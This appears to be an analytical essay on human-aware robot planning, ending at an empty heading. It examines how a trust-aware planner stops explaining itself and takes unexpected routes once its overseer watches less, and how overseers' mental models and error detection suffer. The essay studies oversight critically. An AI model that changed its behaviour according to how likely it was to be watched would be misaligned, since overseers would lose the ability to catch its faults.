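# How an overseer's understanding of a trusted robot changes when the robot acts without explanation

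## The robot, the overseer and the gap between their models

Human-aware planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a robot should choose its actions when a person, the overseer, is responsible for them. The overseer assigns the robot its tasks, may watch it work and can stop it. Much of the field's research tries to make robots understandable, by having them either do what the overseer expects or explain why they are doing something else. Both take time, so some designs let a robot stop making this effort once the overseer trusts it. From then on, the robot takes whatever actions it calculates to be best. It is unclear whether the overseer still understands such a robot, or would notice if something went wrong with it.

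For example, a hospital robot might carry supplies from a loading dock to a ward. The route through the public corridors takes 12 steps, but a service door partway along cuts it to 6. The robot has a pass that opens the door. Nobody has told the overseer about the pass, so they believe the door is locked to the robot and expect it to take the 12-step route. The robot then turns off towards the service door.

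### Two models of one robot

A planning robot works from a model of its task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a model with five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if it leads from the starting state to the goal, and optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

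The robot plans with its own model, written $M^R$. The overseer's model, written $M^R_h$ and also called the mental model, has the same five parts and contains what the overseer believes the robot's model to be. This is an idealisation, since people do not carry lists of preconditions in their heads, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that most work in the field assumes perfectly rational humans.

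In the hospital the two models are almost identical. They share the floor plan, the goal and a cost of one per step. In both, going through the service door has the precondition of holding a pass, but only the robot's model includes the pass in the starting state. The short route is therefore valid in the robot's model and costs 6. In the overseer's model the robot stops at the door and never reaches the goal, so by the usual convention the plan's cost is infinite.

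The overseer's model can differ from the robot's in any of its parts, and the overseer can overestimate the robot as easily as underestimate it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot waiter that cannot fit between two tables. The customers don't know this, so they expect it to take the direct path and see no reason for it to go the long way round.

In both cases the robot is right but looks wrong. Observers are surprised when behaviour doesn't match their model, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the behaviour or the model is at fault. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who astonishes onlookers by playing an optimal chess move.

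### Three choices and a score

Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* that a plan that is optimal in the robot's model can be suboptimal in the human's, and so baffle the human. The robot can give up some efficiency and do what the human expects. Or it can keep its optimal plan and explain it with facts that change the human's model until the plan makes sense there, which the paper calls model reconciliation. A robot can also follow its optimal plan without explaining it.

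To compare these choices, the field scores how well a plan fits expectations. It calls a plan explicable when it matches what the observer expected. In the notation of Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, the explicability score of a plan $\pi$ is

$$EX(\pi) = -\,\delta(\pi^E, \pi)$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expected plan and $\delta$ is some measure of the distance between the two plans. A score of 0 means that the robot did exactly what the overseer expected. Scores fall without limit as the plan gets stranger.

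The usual distance is the difference in cost between the two routes, which depends on whose model supplies the costs. In the overseer's model the door is locked, so the short route has infinite cost and scores minus infinity, which is useless for arithmetic. Zahedi and Sreedharan took the costs from the robot's model in their evaluation. In that model the expected route costs 12 and the short one costs 6, so the distance is 6 and the score is −6.

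Explaining also takes effort. One simple convention is to count one unit of effort for each fact communicated, and the hospital robot has only one fact to communicate, that it holds a pass.

| Choice | Travel | Explanation | Total cost | Score | What the overseer believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expected plan | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | The door is locked to the robot |
| Explain, then take the short route | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0, once the overseer has the fact | The robot can open the door |
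| Take the short route, unexplained | 6 | 0 | 6 | −6 | Depends on whether the overseer watches, and on what they infer |

The first choice is not always available. The robot waiter cannot do what its customers expect at any price.

A designer can also have the robot weigh cost against surprise by minimising the total cost plus a weight $w$ times the distance from the expected plan. The unexplained short route then scores $6 + 6w$ and the explained one 7, so silence is better only when $w$ is below one sixth. Because the explanation adds only 1 to the cost, a robot that gives even modest weight to expectations should explain. Real explanations often add more, since they take up the overseer's attention as well as the robot's time, and Chakraborti and colleagues warn that too much communication adds to a human teammate's mental load. The trust-based planner favours silence further because it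 also accounts for how likely the overseer is to be watching.

Cost difference is one candidate for $\delta$. Sreedharan and colleagues list others, among them the share of actions that two plans do not have in common. If the two hospital routes share only their first and last moves, they have 2 of the 16 distinct actions in common, and the distance is 1 − 2/16, or 0.875. Nobody knows in advance which distance a given overseer has in mind. One remedy is to fit a formula to people's ratings of robot plans, though the result is still an approximation.

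For the overseer's understanding, the last column of the table matters more than the score. The 12-step route scores a perfect 0 but leaves the false belief about the door unchanged. If anything, it supports that belief, since a robot with a pass would presumably have used it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) gives explanations and interpretable behaviour the same objective, to shrink the distance between the robot's model and the user's expectation of it. Explanations can do this, as can behaviour that reveals something new about the robot, but behaviour that merely conforms to the user's expectation does not. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish the two as "model-communication" and "model-following". The hospital case shows why this distinction is needed, since a robot can be perfectly explicable for years to an overseer who is wrong about it.

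### Trust without an accurate model

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) uses a definition of trust from Mayer and colleagues. You trust someone if you are willing to be vulnerable to what they do, expecting them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. According to Zahedi and Sreedharan, a robot's overseer can accept that vulnerability either by leaving the robot unwatched or by watching it do something odd and letting it continue.

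Neither requires an accurate picture of the robot. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, show why in formal terms. They treat trust as relative to a contract, some standard that the robot has to meet, and let it rise with the overseer's estimate of the chance that the robot will meet it:

$$P(\text{contract}) = \sum_{M} P(\text{contract} \mid M)\, P(M)$$

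The sum runs over all the models the overseer thinks the robot might have, each weighted by how likely the overseer thinks it is. Trust is appropriate when this estimate equals the robot's true chance of success.

Suppose the contract is that supplies reach the ward within half an hour. The overseer gives a 90% probability to the model in which the door is locked to the robot and 10% to the model in which the robot has a pass. Under either model, the robot would be on time in 95% of deliveries, so the overseer's estimate of on-time delivery is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95. If the robot has a pass and really is on time that often, the overseer's trust is exactly appropriate, even though the overseer gives 90% probability to the wrong model of how the robot gets there.

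A different contract might require the supplies to arrive on time and the robot to stay out of the service corridor, where staff store oxygen cylinders. The robot would still succeed 95% of the time in the locked-door model, but never in the pass model. The overseer would estimate an 85.5% chance of success, when the true chance is zero. An inaccurate model doesn't harm trust as long as the competing models make the same predictions about what the overseer cares about. When their predictions differ, the same false belief leads to what Miller calls unwarranted trust, which a long record of punctual deliveries would not have revealed.

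### Measuring the overseer's model

Trust in a robot doesn't always track the accuracy of the overseer's model of it, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. Trust questionnaires record how people feel about a machine. The Muir questionnaire, which Zahedi and Sreedharan gave their participants after every round, has four items: predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Even the predictability item doesn't test understanding, because participants can rate a robot as highly predictable without having to predict anything it does. Miller notes that such scales measure perceived trust, and that people's ratings often fail to match their behavior. A better test of trust is whether people rely on the machine when a mistake would have consequences for them. Reliance still doesn't measure the accuracy of their model, since the hospital overseer could rely on the robot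 every day without being able to name its route.

To measure accuracy, researchers ask people what the robot will do and check the answers. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, did this with nursing staff who worked alongside a patrol robot. One question was what the robot does after it raises an alarm about a closed door. The options included waiting beside the door, carrying on patrolling, and leaving and avoiding the room until someone has dealt with the alarm. The staff also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The share of correct answers measures objective understanding, and the ratings measure subjective understanding. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) also measures accuracy and confidence separately. Participants guess whether objects lie inside a robot's field of view, and the percentage of correct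 guesses measures the accuracy of their mental model. They rate their confidence on a seven-point scale.

Prediction tests also have a weakness, which is that people can score well with an inaccurate description of the system. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found this with social media feeds instead of robots, in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed 1,250 people a feed sorted by one of 25 ranking algorithms, gave them practice questions with feedback, and then had them predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would score 50%, and participants whose description of the algorithm matched it completely got 97.5% right. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a description that matched weakly or not at all. Many of them had picked a feature correlated with the true one, such as retweets when the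 algorithm counted only likes.

A good score shows only that a person's model gives the right answers on the cases tested. If one delivery in ten runs near the service door, the hospital overseer can score nine out of ten and still hold the false belief. Only a delivery on which the two models give different answers can expose it. A score can also understate how accurate a person's model is. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an explicable plan need not be predictable. If two public routes both took 12 steps, even an overseer with a perfect model would often name the wrong one.

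### What "drift" can mean

People who worry that an overseer will lose track of a robot over time may have any of three different processes in mind.

1. *The overseer's beliefs move away from the truth.* The robot stays the same. The overseer sees it heading for the service door, decides that its navigation is faulty, and starts to expect wrong turns everywhere. On a repeated prediction test the answers change and the score drops.
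2. *The robot or its tasks change while the beliefs stand still.* Last month the robot had no pass and the overseer was right about the door. Then a technician issued one. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of search and rescue, where a human and a robot may begin with the same model and diverge as the robot's better sensors bring in more information. On a repeated test the answers are the same as before, and more of them are wrong.
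3. *Confidence grows while accuracy does not.* The overseer sees the robot every day and feels more and more familiar with it, without learning anything about the door. The test score stays flat and the self-ratings climb.

The gap between the two models widens when the overseer's beliefs shift or the robot changes, and "model drift" properly refers to this widening. As the gap widens, the overseer's predictions get worse. Growing confidence doesn't change the gap, but it gives the overseer less reason to look for it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users' Mental Models of Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues propose tracking these changes by plotting real and perceived understanding over time as separate curves. They also split each into completeness, how many aspects of the robot a person knows about, and correctness, how accurate that knowledge is. The hospital overseer's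 knowledge is incomplete about the pass and incorrect about the door.

An unexplained action does not have to cause drift. If the robot takes the short route every day and the overseer never looks, the overseer's belief about the door is as wrong after a year as it was on the first morning, and they have missed a year of chances to correct it. If the overseer does look, the result depends on how they interpret what they see, and they may well guess right.

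### Why the gap matters for catching errors

An overseer notices a fault by comparing what the robot does with what it should be doing, and that comparison depends on how accurate the overseer's model is. Suppose someone enters the wrong destination one day, and the robot heads for the service door to take the supplies to a different ward. An overseer who knew about the pass, and knew which deliveries use the door, could see that this one should not. An overseer who thinks the door is locked sees the same puzzling turn as on every other morning, and may have learned to ignore it because the supplies have always arrived.

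Trust makes this more likely. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people put off asking those they trust for explanations, even when the behaviour makes no sense to them. They also argue that explanations help people discover how an AI system fails, especially one that learned from raw data and may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Together, these points suggest that people will rarely ask for explanations in the relationships where a hidden fault could do the most damage.

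Zahedi and Sreedharan avoid the problem by assuming that the robot's model of the task is correct. Under that assumption, an unwatched robot does no serious harm and complete trust is a reasonable goal. They acknowledge that the assumption "need not always be true", and suggest that a robot unsure of its model could assign a heavy penalty to failing while unobserved, which would stop it from building more trust than it deserves. This safeguard works only if the robot's uncertainty covers the thing it is wrong about. A robot with a wrong destination and no doubts about it would act as it would without the penalty, and the overseer would be the only remaining check.

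Two questions therefore need evidence: whether an overseer's predictions of a trusted robot get worse once it stops explaining itself, and whether the overseer then misses faults they would otherwise have caught. An overseer can miss these faults even if their model of the robot is no worse than before, because they may have stopped checking when the robot surprises them.

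## How a robot is designed to stop explaining once it is trusted

Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner lets a robot build trust by behaving as the overseer expects, even when that is less efficient, and use that trust later. As trust rises, the overseer watches less often, so the robot can follow its own most efficient plans with less risk of being stopped. The objective is efficiency over many tasks, and trust matters only because it improves that efficiency. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) had already concluded, using an earlier trust-based planner, that maximising trust alone may not improve a team's performance.

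### Trust levels and plans

For each task, an ordinary planning program first produces a few candidate plans. A Markov decision process then picks one based on how much the overseer trusts the robot at the time. A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

The states are levels of trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan used four, dividing a trust score between 0 and 1 into quarters. They assume the robot knows the current level, perhaps by asking the overseer. Each level has its own task, as when a supervisor gives different jobs to a robot they trust more. The robot knows all the tasks in advance.

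At each level, the robot can follow the expected plan, its own optimal plan without explanation, or a compromise between the two. The planner also counts a more efficient plan as expected if it comes with enough explanation to look optimal to the overseer.

In their evaluations, Zahedi and Sreedharan left out the balanced plan and had the robot choose between the other two.

### How trust rises and falls

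At trust level $i$ the overseer watches a task with probability $\omega(i)$, the monitoring rate, which falls as trust rises. An expected plan moves trust up one level with certainty, whether or not the overseer watches. For any other plan $\pi$, the outcome depends on watching:

$$P(i \to i+1) = 1 - \omega(i)$$

$$P(i \to i) = \omega(i)\,p(\pi)$$

$$P(i \to i-1) = \omega(i)\,(1 - p(\pi))$$

Here $p(\pi)$ is the chance that an overseer who watches the plan keeps their current level of trust, and it is higher for plans closer to what they expected. Trust cannot rise above the top level, so an unwatched task leaves it unchanged for an overseer at that level. For the evaluations, Zahedi and Sreedharan set $p$ to 0 for unexplained optimal plans, so an overseer who sees one always loses a level of trust.

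The first equation matters most for the overseer's understanding. When an overseer who wasn't watching learns that the robot finished the job, their trust rises as much as it would have if the robot had followed the expected plan. In the hospital, the overseer learns that the supplies reached the ward and has no reason to doubt that the robot took the public corridors. The robot gains the same trust as if it had, but travels half as far. Trust can therefore reach its highest level over a series of deliveries even if the overseer is wrong about the route every time.

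### Costs and patience

The cost of a plan also depends on whether the overseer is watching:

$$C(i,\pi) = (1-\omega(i))\,C_e(\pi) + \omega(i)\,C_{ob}(\pi)$$

$C_e$ is the cost of carrying out the whole plan, including any explanation. $C_{ob}$ is the cost when the overseer watches. Zahedi and Sreedharan expect a watching overseer to stop an unexpected plan at some point, so for such a plan $C_{ob}$ is the cost of the steps taken before the overseer stops it, plus a penalty for the unfinished task.

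The robot minimises the sum of these costs over the present and all future tasks, with the cost of a task $n$ tasks ahead multiplied by $\gamma^n$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, only the present task matters, but when it is near 1, accepting a higher cost now to gain trust for later can be worthwhile.

In an invented example, a version of the hospital robot cannot explain itself and has the same delivery to make at every trust level. The expected route has a cost of 12 and the short one 6. If the overseer is watching when the robot tries the short route, they stop it at the service door after 4 steps, and the missed delivery adds 12, for a total cost of 16. The average cost of trying the short route is $6(1-\omega) + 16\omega$, or $6 + 10\omega$, where $\omega$ is the monitoring rate. This is below 12 whenever $\omega$ is below 0.6.

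Zahedi and Sreedharan later estimated monitoring rates of 0.721, 0.638, 0.523 and 0.233 for their four levels. At those rates, the short route has an average cost of 13.2, 12.4, 11.2 and 8.3. A robot that considered only the present task would follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and take the short route at the two higher ones.

Considering later tasks can change the robot's choice at the third level of trust. There the expected plan is certain to raise trust to the top level, while the short route has a 52% chance of dropping it to the second. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the short route still has the lower total cost, 13.8 against 14.1. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, which gives later tasks more weight, the expected plan has the lower total cost, 20.7 against 21.2, so the robot keeps doing what the overseer expects until trust reaches the top level.

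The example changes if the robot can explain itself at a cost of 1, because every explained delivery then has a cost of 7 and raises trust. For a single task, the unexplained short route has a lower cost only if the overseer watches fewer than one delivery in ten, which is well below the lowest of the four rates. The case for a silent robot therefore depends on explanations being impossible or having a high cost.

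### The usual policy, and an exception

A policy is a rule that assigns a plan to each trust level. Zahedi and Sreedharan varied the monitoring rates, the discount factor, the trust value attached to each level and the order of the tasks to see how much the policy depended on them. Most settings produced the same policy, in which the robot follows the plan its overseer expects at the two lower trust levels and the optimal plan, without explanation, at the two higher ones. Zahedi and Sreedharan call this result very robust, but all these tests used the same four office errands on a grid map.

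In a demonstration with a simulated Mars rover, the overseer is an astronaut who doesn't know that the rover can carry several kinds of sample at once. The astronaut expects it to empty its store before picking up the next sample, and to send back soil and metal data before taking a picture. In the first task, the rover has to report on metal at two sites. The expected plan takes seven actions, including emptying the store, which the optimal plan omits.

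Zahedi and Sreedharan set the monitoring rates at 1, 0.74, 0.49 and 0.24, from the lowest trust level to the highest. The resulting policy used the plans the overseer expected at the first three levels and the optimal plan only at the highest. Starting from the lowest trust level, its expected discounted cost was 179.34, against 415.89 for a rover that always acted as expected. Both numbers come from the model, and nobody supervised the rover. They attribute the switch to the optimal plan to an overseer who is "likely never to observe the rover", although at a rate of 0.24 this overseer still watches about one task in four.

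### The experiment with people

To test the planner on people, Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 participants, nearly all students at the researchers' university. Each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. At the start of each round, the participant chose either to watch the robot step by step, with a button to stop it, or to label images for extra points. Afterwards, they learned whether the robot had reached its goal, then filled in the Muir trust questionnaire. Their average questionnaire score set the trust level, which determined the next task.

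The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's best route looked wrong to them and, in three of the four tasks, impossible. Participants were told to expect the shortest path and warned that the robot might have a different understanding of the map, which could be right or wrong.

The scoring favoured labelling images over watching the robot. Participants earned 100 points if the robot succeeded and another 100 for labelling images. If the robot failed while they were labelling, they lost 200 points but kept the 100 for the labels. If they watched and stopped a faulty robot, they earned 50. Someone who could spot every failure would therefore do better by labelling whenever they thought the robot had more than a 60% chance of success. Both of the robot's plans for every task reached the goal in its own map, which the design treats as correct, so there were no real faults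 to catch and watching could never earn more points than labelling.

The robot followed the trust-based policy, always took the expected plan, always took the optimal plan, or chose between those two plans at random. Before the analysis, Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had not seen enough of the robot. They do not state how many people remained, but the degrees of freedom and effect sizes of their tests imply the numbers below.

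| Robot's behaviour | Recruited | Left after exclusion | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-based policy | 24 | 18 | 25% |
| Always expected | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 45% |
| Always optimal | 17 | 13 | 24% |

The rule excluded about a third of the participants from the analysis. These were the people who watched least, even though the planner is meant to produce overseers who rarely watch. The rule also excluded very different shares of the four groups, so the comparisons between them are no longer fully randomized.

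Among those who remained, average trust in the last round was 0.74 with the trust-based policy, 0.55 with the random robot and 0.39 with the robot that always took its optimal plan. Trust rose significantly between the first and last rounds for the trust-based robot and the robot that always acted as expected, but not for the other two. The standardised increase was nearly twice as large for the robot that always acted as expected, but Zahedi and Sreedharan found no significant difference between the two trends and suggest that the trust-based policy builds trust about as well. The comparison included 28 people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

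### Checking the cost comparison

The main claim for the planner is that it saves money and effort. Zahedi and Sreedharan added the robot's plan costs to the minutes that participants spent watching. They report an average total of 156 (SD 41) for the trust-based policy and 3,170 (SD 4,045) for the robot that always acted as expected ($t = 9.63$).

These figures are inconsistent. The $t$ statistic is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. With groups of 18 and 10 people, the reported standard deviations give a $t$ of about 3.2, or 2.4 if the test allows for unequal variances. The larger standard deviation is also impossible. No plan cost more than 500 and watching added about 3 per round, so nobody's total over ten rounds could exceed roughly 5,030. Ten totals between 0 and 5,030 that average 3,170 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2,600.

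The most likely explanation is a reporting error. If the true standard deviation is about 1,348, a third of the printed one, the test gives exactly 9.63. The standard deviation for ten people is found by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 9 and then taking the square root, and leaving out the division makes the result three times too large. If that happened, the test is sound and only the printed deviation is wrong. Even the lowest recalculated value would pass the study's 5% threshold, so the trust-based robot had the lower cost either way.

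How much cheaper depends almost entirely on one task.

| Task, by trust level | Expected plan | Optimal plan | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, lowest trust | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 53% |
| 4, highest trust | 500 | 19 | 96% |

The expected route for the fourth task had a cost of 13 on the participants' map but 500 on the robot's, because clearing or crossing rubble adds a high cost. This task belonged to the highest trust level, so a robot that always acted as expected had to take the 500-cost route whenever its overseer trusted it most. In the other three tasks, the optimal plan reduced the cost by between a quarter and about half.

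The comparison also lacks a robot that explains itself. By the planner's definition, the expected plan may be a low-cost plan with an explanation attached. For the fourth task, that plan would have a cost of 19 plus the cost of telling the overseer about the rubble. The experiment shows that a trusted robot can save a great deal by avoiding needless detours, but not that it saves much by staying silent.

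### Does an unexpected plan always cost trust?

The results for the robot that always took its optimal plan fit the assumption that an overseer loses trust after seeing such a plan. A later experiment by Zahedi and colleagues fits it less well. They told 21 people that a robot had to put a purple block in a bowl and should always do its task in the easiest way. One purple block was easy to reach. The participants' average trust went up after they watched a video in which the robot instead took two red blocks off another purple block and used that one.

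The participants had not seen the robot work before, so they learned from the video that it could do the job. Their ratings of its performance rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.21, but their ratings of its process barely rose, at 0.10. The roundabout plan was also only wasteful, whereas most of the optimal plans in the earlier experiment looked impossible on the participants' map. Overseers may forgive inefficiency more readily than behaviour they cannot make sense of. Either way, a fixed rule that every sighting lowers trust by one level is too simple.

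Expected behaviour may not always build trust either. Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the planner, points out that an overseer may expect a robot to perform badly, and a robot that does so gives them no reason to trust it more. Zahedi adds that people with little trust in a system may take its explanations for excuses. The planner relies on explanations most when trust is lowest, which is when people may be least willing to accept them.

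### How often the overseer would see an unexplained plan

Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated their monitoring rates from the choices of participants in the three groups that did not use the trust-based policy. We can use these rates to calculate how a long working relationship under the planner would look. They did not publish the calculation below, which assumes the usual policy and that trust always falls when the overseer sees an unexplained optimal plan.

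Let $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ be the long-run shares of tasks at the second, third and fourth trust levels. The first level's share is zero, because the robot leaves that level after one task and never returns. In the long run, trust must move up from each level as often as it comes back down.

1. Every task at the second level moves trust up to the third, and 52.3% of tasks at the third move it back down. So $x_2 = 0.523\,x_3$.
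2. At the third level the overseer looks away for 47.7% of tasks, which moves trust up. At the fourth they watch 23.3% of tasks, which moves it down. So $0.477\,x_3 = 0.233\,x_4$, and $x_4 = 2.047\,x_3$.
3. The shares add up to 1, so $x_3 = 1/3.570 = 0.280$, $x_2 = 0.147$ and $x_4 = 0.573$.

At the second level, which accounts for 15% of all tasks, the robot acts as expected. At the other two, it follows its optimal plan without explanation. The overseer watches it do so in $0.523 \times 0.280 + 0.233 \times 0.573$, or 28%, of all tasks. The remaining 57% are unexplained and unwatched.

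The shares change under other assumptions, but most tasks still go unexplained. Zahedi's dissertation gives a second set of estimated rates (0.673, 0.628, 0.565 and 0.282). The other variations below use the original rates.

| Assumption | Unexplained, unwatched | Unexplained, watched | As expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual policy, original rates | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Usual policy, second set of rates | 50% | 32% | 18% |
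| Expected plans at the third level too, as with the rover | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| Seeing an unexplained plan never lowers trust | 77% | 23% | 0% |

The third row shows that a robot that waits for full trust before it stops acting as expected ends up with more unexplained, unwatched tasks than one that switches earlier. Waiting mostly reduces how much the overseer sees, because the robot falls back less often and so spends more of its time at the top level, where the overseer seldom looks.

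Under the usual policy, the overseer still watches about 37% of all tasks, counting those where the robot acts as expected. In three quarters of the tasks they watch, the robot follows a plan it hasn't explained. The hospital overseer would therefore repeatedly see the robot turn towards the service door, and could in principle work out that it has a pass.

These shares describe the model's behaviour and are only as reliable as its monitoring rates, which come from students who earned more points by not watching. Trust completely determines the monitoring rate in the planner, but it predicted the students' choices only weakly. In a larger dataset from the same experiment, Zahedi found a correlation of −0.21 between trust and the decision to watch, so trust accounted for about 4% of the variation.

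### What the planner leaves out

The planner tracks how much the overseer trusts the robot, but it keeps the overseer's model of the robot the same from task to task. After fifty deliveries through the service door, some in plain view, the planner still assumes the overseer believes the door is locked to the robot. Zahedi's dissertation formalizes the starting point as an overseer who assigns the robot's true model a probability of zero. Bayesian updating could never raise that probability, because it only shifts belief among possibilities that a person already considers.

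The assumption that tasks are independent also makes the planner undervalue explanations, especially of facts that come up often. If the hospital robot mentions its pass once, the overseer should expect the short route from then on, and the robot can take it every day without surprising anyone or explaining again. But the planner would penalize the explanation each time, because it assumes that nothing the overseer learns in one task carries over to the next.

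In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a planner for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. The planner estimates the driver's current strategy, which can change quickly, and the driver's belief about whether the car will give way, which changes slowly. It bases both estimates on the driver's actions and how close the two vehicles get to each other.

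This planner, however, is designed to influence the driver. When the car was predictable and always accommodating, drivers learned to keep it from merging. The adaptive version therefore became less predictable whenever too few of its recent merges had succeeded, or when the driver seemed confident that it would give way. Mun and colleagues had 30 people drive 20 merges with each of three versions. On a seven-point scale, drivers' median rating of how well they could anticipate the car was 6 for the predictable version and 4 for the adaptive one. Their median trust ratings were 5 and 3. These drivers were negotiating with the car rather than supervising it, but a supervised robot could also use its estimate of what people believe about it to become less predictable, which would make it harder to oversee.

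Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment cannot show whether overseers came to understand the robot better or worse, because participants reported only how predictable the robot seemed and never predicted a route. If participants had drawn the path they expected before each round, the drawings would have shown whether those who watched the robot cross an apparently closed part of the map had changed their understanding of the robot.

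The assumption with the most serious consequences is that the robot's model of the task is correct. Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest a heavy penalty for failing unobserved, but this remedy depends on the robot being uncertain about its model. They note that a robot that learned its model from data may have an explicit estimate of this uncertainty, and that a designer can also add uncertainty deliberately. An unobserved failure would also quickly reduce trust in the robot.

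It is less clear how such a robot would use the actions it has to limit the overseer's trust. An expected plan always raises trust, and so does any plan the overseer doesn't watch. Unless the robot fails, trust falls only when the overseer sees an unexpected plan. A robot that calculated that it needed more supervision would have to let the overseer see it follow an unexpected plan, because the planner has no action for asking the overseer to watch.

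Zahedi's dissertation describes a design for single tasks that directly sets how much the overseer watches. The robot may take a risky shortcut if it expects too little supervision, so the method calculates the least watching that keeps it on the safe route. In one simulated delivery, this was 10 of 29 steps. Half of the 26 participants were told this number and ended up watching about that much. The other half had to find a level themselves, and in the final round their levels still differed significantly from the optimum. In an earlier study of the same problem, 15 participants who had been doing well tried watching less and lost heavily when the robot took the riskier route.

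## What an overseer infers from an unexplained action

An overseer who sees the hospital robot go through the service door has good evidence that the door isn't locked to it. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner leaves this out, but a real overseer will try to make sense of what they saw. Their conclusion depends heavily on which explanations occur to them.

### Several possible models

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an observer who has several models of the robot in mind and shifts belief among them as the robot acts. The shift follows Bayes' rule:

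$$P(M \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M'} P(\tau \mid M')\,P(M')}$$

Here $M$ is one of the models the overseer considers possible, and $\tau$ is the behaviour they have seen so far. The prior $P(M)$ is how probable they thought the model was beforehand. The likelihood $P(\tau \mid M)$ is the chance that a robot with that model would behave this way. Dividing by the sum in the denominator, which covers all the possible models $M'$, makes the new probabilities, the posteriors, add up to 1.

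A common choice of likelihood makes cheap behaviour more probable:

$$P(\tau \mid M) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_M(\tau)}$$

$C_M(\tau)$ is the cost of the behaviour according to model $M$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the overseer expects the robot to choose low-cost plans. An overseer with a very large $\beta$ expects only optimal plans, while one with $\beta = 0$ finds every behaviour equally likely. A low $\beta$ can also describe an overseer who can't distinguish routes of similar cost, so the likelihood reflects the overseer's limits as well as the robot's.

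The set also contains the unknown-model hypothesis, $M^0$, that the robot follows some model the overseer hasn't thought of. It gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the robot moved at random. In this account, behaviour is more explicable the more belief the overseer keeps in the other models. The distance scores described earlier compare the robot's plan with one expected plan, so they penalise any route the overseer didn't predict. In the Bayesian account, such a route can still score well if the overseer can explain it afterwards.

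### Working through the service door

Suppose the overseer starts with a probability of 0.85 that the door is locked to the robot, 0.05 that the robot has a pass and 0.10 for the unknown model. (Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the unknown model starts below all the others. But an overseer could easily find "something I haven't thought of" more probable than a pass nobody has mentioned.)

The likelihoods are invented too. The locked-door model gives the short route 0.01 instead of 0 because, although the robot can't open the door, someone might have propped it open. The pass model gives that route 0.5. The unknown model gives it 0.05, the same as if the robot chose at random among 20 possible routes.

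| Model | Prior | Likelihood of the short route | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked to the robot | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.0085 | 0.22 |
| The robot has a pass | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.65 |
| Unknown model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.13 |

Seeing one unexplained action raises the probability the overseer assigns to the true model from 5% to 65%, and seeing a second raises it to 97%.

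The same calculation can also make an overseer confident in a false explanation. An overseer who has never considered a pass might suspect that the robot ignores door restrictions. If that explanation has the same prior and likelihood, its probability also reaches 65% after one sighting and 97% after two.

If the overseer considers both that the robot ignores restrictions and that it has a pass, watching the same route again won't help them choose, because both explanations predict it equally well. Suppose they split the 0.05 into 0.04 for ignoring restrictions and 0.01 for having a pass. After two sightings the probabilities are 78% and 19%, still about four to one. The overseer is now almost sure that the robot can go through the door, but knows no more than before about whether it is allowed to. To find out, they would have to watch it at a door that such a pass wouldn't open.

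An overseer to whom neither idea occurs has only the locked door, at 0.90, and the unknown model, at 0.10. The first sighting raises the unknown model to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.05} \approx 0.36$$

and the second raises it to 0.74. This overseer realises that their picture of the robot is wrong but has nothing to put in its place.

The robot does the same thing in all these cases. Watching it can correct, mislead or merely unsettle the overseer, depending on the hypotheses they already had.

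In the formal treatment, though, the probability of the unknown model after a sighting depends on how many routes the robot could take. With 200 possible routes instead of 20, the unknown model would give each a likelihood of only 0.005, less than the 0.01 from the locked-door model. A sighting would then lower the probability of the unknown model from 10% to about 5%, and the overseer would conclude that someone had propped the door open. It seems unlikely that people become less willing to admit ignorance about a robot because it has more ways to move.

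### When nothing the overseer has in mind fits

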